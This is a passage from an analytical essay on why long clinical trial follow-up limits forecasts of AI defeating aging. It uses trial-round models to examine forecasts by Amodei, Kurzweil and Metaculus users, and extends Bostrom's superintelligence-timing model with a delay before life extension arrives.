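| Getting permission for an early trial | about twice as long in the United States as in Australia | simpler rules |
| Recruiting volunteers | 10,000 to 16,000 people for an osteoporosis drug | more hospitals, better matching, or a marker that allows smaller trials |
| Getting a marker accepted | 12 years for bone density | shared trial data and faster review |

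Only the first of these delays is biological. AI can help with the paperwork in the others, but it cannot make a funder pay or a regulator change the rules. Amodei suggests that AI might eventually help create places where trials face less bureaucracy, but people could also create them now.

Shorter trials also attract more investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared research on blood cancers and solid tumors. The FDA accepted quick surrogate endpoints in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumors, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment. A company's patent term keeps running during a trial, so a slow trial leaves fewer years to sell the drug under patent. The researchers estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23 percent. A reliable marker of aging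 would therefore lead to more trials as well as shorter ones.

Without such a marker, funders can still start long trials earlier. If they began TAME and a few similar trials in 2027, and froze blood samples from every volunteer, researchers would have six years of randomized follow-up by 2033. Waiting until a much more capable AI system needed the data would delay the start of those six years.

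## What this means for forecasts of when AI could defeat aging

A forecast that AI will "defeat aging" by a certain year could mean that an effective treatment will exist by then, that doctors will know it works, or that most people will have it. These milestones, which we can call discovery, proof and access, could be decades apart.

Researchers may already have discovered a drug that slows human aging. If metformin does, an effective treatment has existed for more than sixty years, but nobody has proved that it works. News reports can blur the difference between discovering a treatment and proving that it works. Insilico's rentosertib trial led to a Fortune article, *Insilico’s co-CEO hopes ‘we might have a chance to stop biological aging’* (Vincent, 2026). The trial may have hinted at a discovery, but it was not proof, because the aging clocks may have been responding to the patients'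 lung disease.

A treatment can be proven to work long before everyone who needs it can get it. Doctors have long had drugs that cure tuberculosis and malaria and control HIV, yet the three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Many of the forecasters the institute surveyed blamed poverty and inadequate health systems. Some people may also not want an aging treatment. In a survey reported in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026), Americans were more interested in aging gracefully than in reversing aging.

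Scarce outcome data mainly delay proof that a treatment works. They also delay discovery if researchers have to wait years to learn that a treatment has failed. They affect access less, although governments and insurers usually want proof before paying.

### A model of trial rounds

Suppose researchers test treatments one at a time until one works. The time until proof is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each round. As in the earlier formula for rounds of work and waiting, AI speeds up the preparation but not the follow-up. The table assumes that each round takes three years of preparation without AI and three years of follow-up, and that the fifth treatment is the first to work, except in the last row. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

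| Scenario | Years until discovery | Years until proof |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 27 | 30 |
| Preparation ten times faster | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| Instant preparation | 12 | 15 |
| Preparation ten times faster, a valid six-month marker, and one final three-year trial | 3.5 | 7 |
| Preparation ten times faster, and the first treatment works | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Making preparation ten times faster saves 13.5 years, but making it instant saves only another 1.5. The remaining 15 years are follow-up, which only fewer or shorter rounds could reduce.

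In the marker scenario, researchers spend four years on five quick rounds and three on the final trial. Without faster preparation, the marker would reduce the total only to 20.5 years. The seven-year total also depends on having the marker ready at the start. If researchers first spent 15 years validating it, proof would take 22 years, longer than with faster preparation and no marker. They could avoid some of that delay by testing treatments while validating the marker.

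Testing several treatments at once could save as much time as the marker. If each treatment has a 20 percent chance of working, researchers who test one at a time will need five rounds on average. If they test three at a time, they will need about two rounds, so with faster preparation they could have proof in about seven years. They would run about six trials instead of five, so the cost would rise by only about a fifth. But this assumes the treatments succeed or fail independently. If all three were based on the same mistaken theory, they would probably fail together.

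The results depend heavily on the length of follow-up. Three years would be far too short to show that a drug slowed aging by a tenth, unless the trial were enormous. With ten years of follow-up, five rounds would take more than 50 years even with faster preparation, and success in the first round would take just over ten. If the treatment made old people so much younger that one year was enough, five rounds would take 6.5 years.

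These differences determine who would live to benefit. An American aged 80 can expect to live another 9.4 years, so only the last two scenarios in the table would bring proof in time for a typical 80-year-old. A typical 40-year-old, with 41 years left, would live to see it in all five.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei predicts that powerful AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. When he wrote this in 2024, he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, in which case that period would end between 2031 and 2036. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* reports that he also suggested life expectancy might double to 150. In January 2025, he told an audience at Davos that a doubling was "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

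Amodei calls doubling life expectancy to 150 "on trend" because it nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75. But skeptics in Ynetnews point out that most of that gain came from vaccines, antibiotics, sanitation and fewer deaths in infancy. Saving a child can add 70 years of life, while saving an 80-year-old from one disease adds far fewer, because another disease is likely to follow. Under the Gompertz law, halving the death rate at every age adds only about eight years to life expectancy. Raising US life expectancy from today's 79 to 150 that way would take about nine halvings, leaving death rates at roughly one five-hundredth of their present level. Doubling life expectancy would therefore almost certainly require slowing or reversing aging itself.

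In the model, Amodei's forecast of about a year per drug and "a few tries" amounts to three to five rounds of about a year each, or three to five years in total. The crucial assumption is that a round takes only a year, because three six-year trials like TAME, run one after another, would take 18 years even if preparation were instant.

Amodei concedes that AI might double the human lifespan before anyone could confirm it, so his five-to-ten-year forecast is easier to defend as a prediction of when AI will discover how to do this than of when anyone will prove that it worked.

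### Kurzweil's escape velocity

Kurzweil forecasts "longevity escape velocity", when medical progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy each year. In Fortune in 2024, he expected "the most diligent and informed people" to reach it by around 2030, and medicine to largely overcome aging by the end of the 2030s. *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent statements, gives his more recent date for escape velocity as around 2032.

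For a whole country to reach escape velocity, death rates at every adult age would have to fall by about 8 percent every year. Under the Gompertz law, a drop of that size gives an adult the risk of death of someone a year younger. US life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, about a sixth of the pace escape velocity requires.

For one person, the claim is weaker and harder to check. A healthy 40-year-old in 2032 could expect to live into the 2070s without any new treatment. If a good treatment arrived in the 2050s and better ones followed, that person might already have been on course in 2032 to escape aging, even though no treatment for aging existed then. Nobody could have confirmed this in 2032, because the person's remaining life expectancy depended on future treatments.

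Kurzweil cites his own health as an example of progress. A recent drug has lowered his LDL cholesterol to 10, and a device outside his body controls his diabetes. These are real advances, but doctors already knew from trials with recorded outcomes that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks, and they have no comparable evidence for any marker of aging.

Kurzweil relies on simulation to get around this. In an interview with Science Friday, he said researchers would go through "all kinds of diseases using simulated biology". In the model, this reduces follow-up time to almost nothing. If simulators cannot yet predict decades of aging, treatments will still need years of follow-up, and proof by 2032 is very unlikely except for a treatment with a large, rapid effect.

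Miller's skepticism implies the opposite assumption, that each round of feedback takes years or decades. A single twenty-year round would take longer than both men's timetables allow, however quickly AI designed the drug. But this argument is about the time needed to prove that a drug works, so it does not rule out discovering one early, or quickly proving one that makes old people much younger.

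### What other forecasters expect

Between June 16 and July 7, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to forecast US life expectancy in 2100. The median forecast was 85 years if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Under the Gompertz law, reaching 95 would mean cutting today's death rates by about three-quarters at every age.

Even the forecast for rapid AI is modest compared with Amodei's or Kurzweil's. It implies that life expectancy will rise by 16 years between 2023 and 2100, compared with 13 over the previous 77 years. Life expectancy would have to rise about five times as fast as that to reach escape velocity. The experts may doubt that a treatment for aging will exist, or that most Americans will get it. Many expected the gains to differ between rich and poor.

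Users of Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, are more optimistic. In October 2025, they estimated in *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021) that this would happen in May 2054, and they gave a 92 percent chance that superintelligence would come first. In *By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend* (2020), they gave a 58 percent chance that treatments would add at least 25 years to the average lifespan of healthy adults by 2067.

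Their most optimistic forecast concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In autumn 2025, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024) showed a 65 percent chance with 88 forecasters, up from 35 percent with 49 forecasters that January. In the model, five years is enough for proof only if researchers need very few rounds or very short ones. But a treatment could become widely available without proof, as many supplements have.

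These forecasts deserve only modest weight, partly because they are not very consistent with each other. Metaculus users expected lifespans to start rising by more than 0.75 years per year in June 2062, eight years after they expected a country to reach the faster rate of one year per year. Differences in the questions' wording and in who answered them may explain some of the gap.

People who work on longevity can be much more pessimistic. One contributor to *Longevity Advocacy in 2025*, a roundup on the website Lifespan.io, put the chance of success within the lifetimes of people now aged 35 to 55 at little more than 0.1 percent.

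### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The timing of life extension also affects arguments about how quickly to build advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for longer lives. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for separate work.

In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left, so about one in 40 dies each year. A successful launch of superintelligence cuts the death rate to one in 1,400, roughly that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which gives people an average of 1,400 more years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately gives people more years on average than never launching if:

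$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. But in the model, the death rate falls at launch, as if discovery, proof and access all happened at once.

Bostrom tests many other assumptions. For example, if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk under the formula would be 33 percent. He also considers death rates that rise or fall before the launch, but not a delay of years between a successful launch and life extension. Yet he says that medical breakthroughs from AI slightly short of AGI would need extensive clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. The same delays could follow the launch of superintelligence.

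We can add such a delay to the model. If people keep dying at the old rate for $L$ years after a successful launch, the average number of years they have left is:

$$\frac{1-e^{-m_0L}}{m_0} + \frac{e^{-m_0L}}{m_1}$$

Here $m_0$ is the old death rate, 1/40, and $m_1$ is the new one, 1/1,400. With a 20-year delay, 39 percent of people die before life extension arrives, and average remaining life falls from 1,400 years to about 865. The table shows the highest acceptable risk for each delay. The last column applies a 3 percent discount rate, which Bostrom also uses, so each year of life counts for about 3 percent less than the one before.

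| Delay after launch | Acceptable risk, all years count equally | Acceptable risk, 3 percent discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% |
| 10 years | 96% | 31% |
| 20 years | 95% | 21% |
| 40 years | 93% | 8% |

If all years count equally, a 40-year delay hardly matters, because the possible gain is many centuries. If later years are discounted, a 20-year delay cuts the acceptable risk by more than half.

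A delay in life extension also changes how long it is worth waiting to make AI safer. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and safety research reduces it by 10 percent of its current value each year. With the 3 percent discount rate, Bostrom's equations give a best waiting time of about 11 years if life extension is immediate and about 18 if it comes 20 years after launch. Without discounting, the best waiting time is about 9.5 years in both cases.

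Bostrom's analysis also includes benefits other than life extension. With the same discounting, a 20-year delay would lower the acceptable risk only from 72 to 60 percent if superintelligence also made life twice as good from the day of launch.

The delay matters most for old people. Bostrom argues that the old and the ill should generally prefer an earlier AI launch because they have less time to wait. But if life extension took 20 years to arrive, most of today's 80-year-olds would die first. They would share the risk of extinction without gaining centuries of extra life, so they would have much less reason to want a fast launch. Their best hope would be to take a treatment as soon as it existed, without waiting for proof that it worked.

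### Using a treatment before proof

If proof took ten years, about 56 percent of 80-year-olds would die before it arrived, compared with about 3 percent of 40-year-olds. The 80-year-olds also have fewer years to lose. Suppose a new drug might either add ten years of life or kill the person immediately. An 80-year-old with 9.4 years left would gain years on average if the drug were slightly more likely to help than to kill. A 40-year-old with 41 years left would need it to be more than four times as likely to help.

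Many people already pay for unproven treatments and bear the risk themselves. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) reports that the number of longevity clinics worldwide grew from fewer than a hundred in 2013 to more than three thousand a decade later.

Other people could learn from longevity clinic customers only if someone recorded what happened to them. Even good records would be hard to interpret, because people who can afford these clinics probably live longer than average anyway. Easy access to a drug could also delay proof of whether it works, since fewer people would join a trial and risk getting a placebo if they could buy the drug instead.

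Widespread early use would be especially dangerous if the drug had a late side effect, like the cancer in the earlier hypothetical, which one user in fifty gets after ten years. About 30 people would get the cancer if 1,500 had taken the drug in a trial, but about 2 million would get it if 100 million had started taking the drug before anyone knew about the risk.

Some evidence that a treatment works could arrive well before long-term proof. The New Yorker describes a prize of up to $81 million, announced by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, for a treatment that, by 2030, makes patients' muscles, brains and immune systems twenty years younger. The long-term effects of a winning treatment would still be unknown, but a frail 80-year-old could reasonably take it for the strength and memory alone.

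A health service could also turn early use of a new drug into a trial. If it had enough for only half the 80-year-olds who wanted the drug, it could choose the first recipients by lottery and compare them with those still waiting. A one-year wait could be long enough to show the benefit of a drug that made old people much younger. If the drug only slowed aging, the wait might have to last a decade, which would be hard to justify once there was enough for everyone.

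The health service could then keep following the first recipients to look for late harms. People who were 40 when the lottery began could wait until 50, then use ten years of other people's results to decide whether to take the drug.
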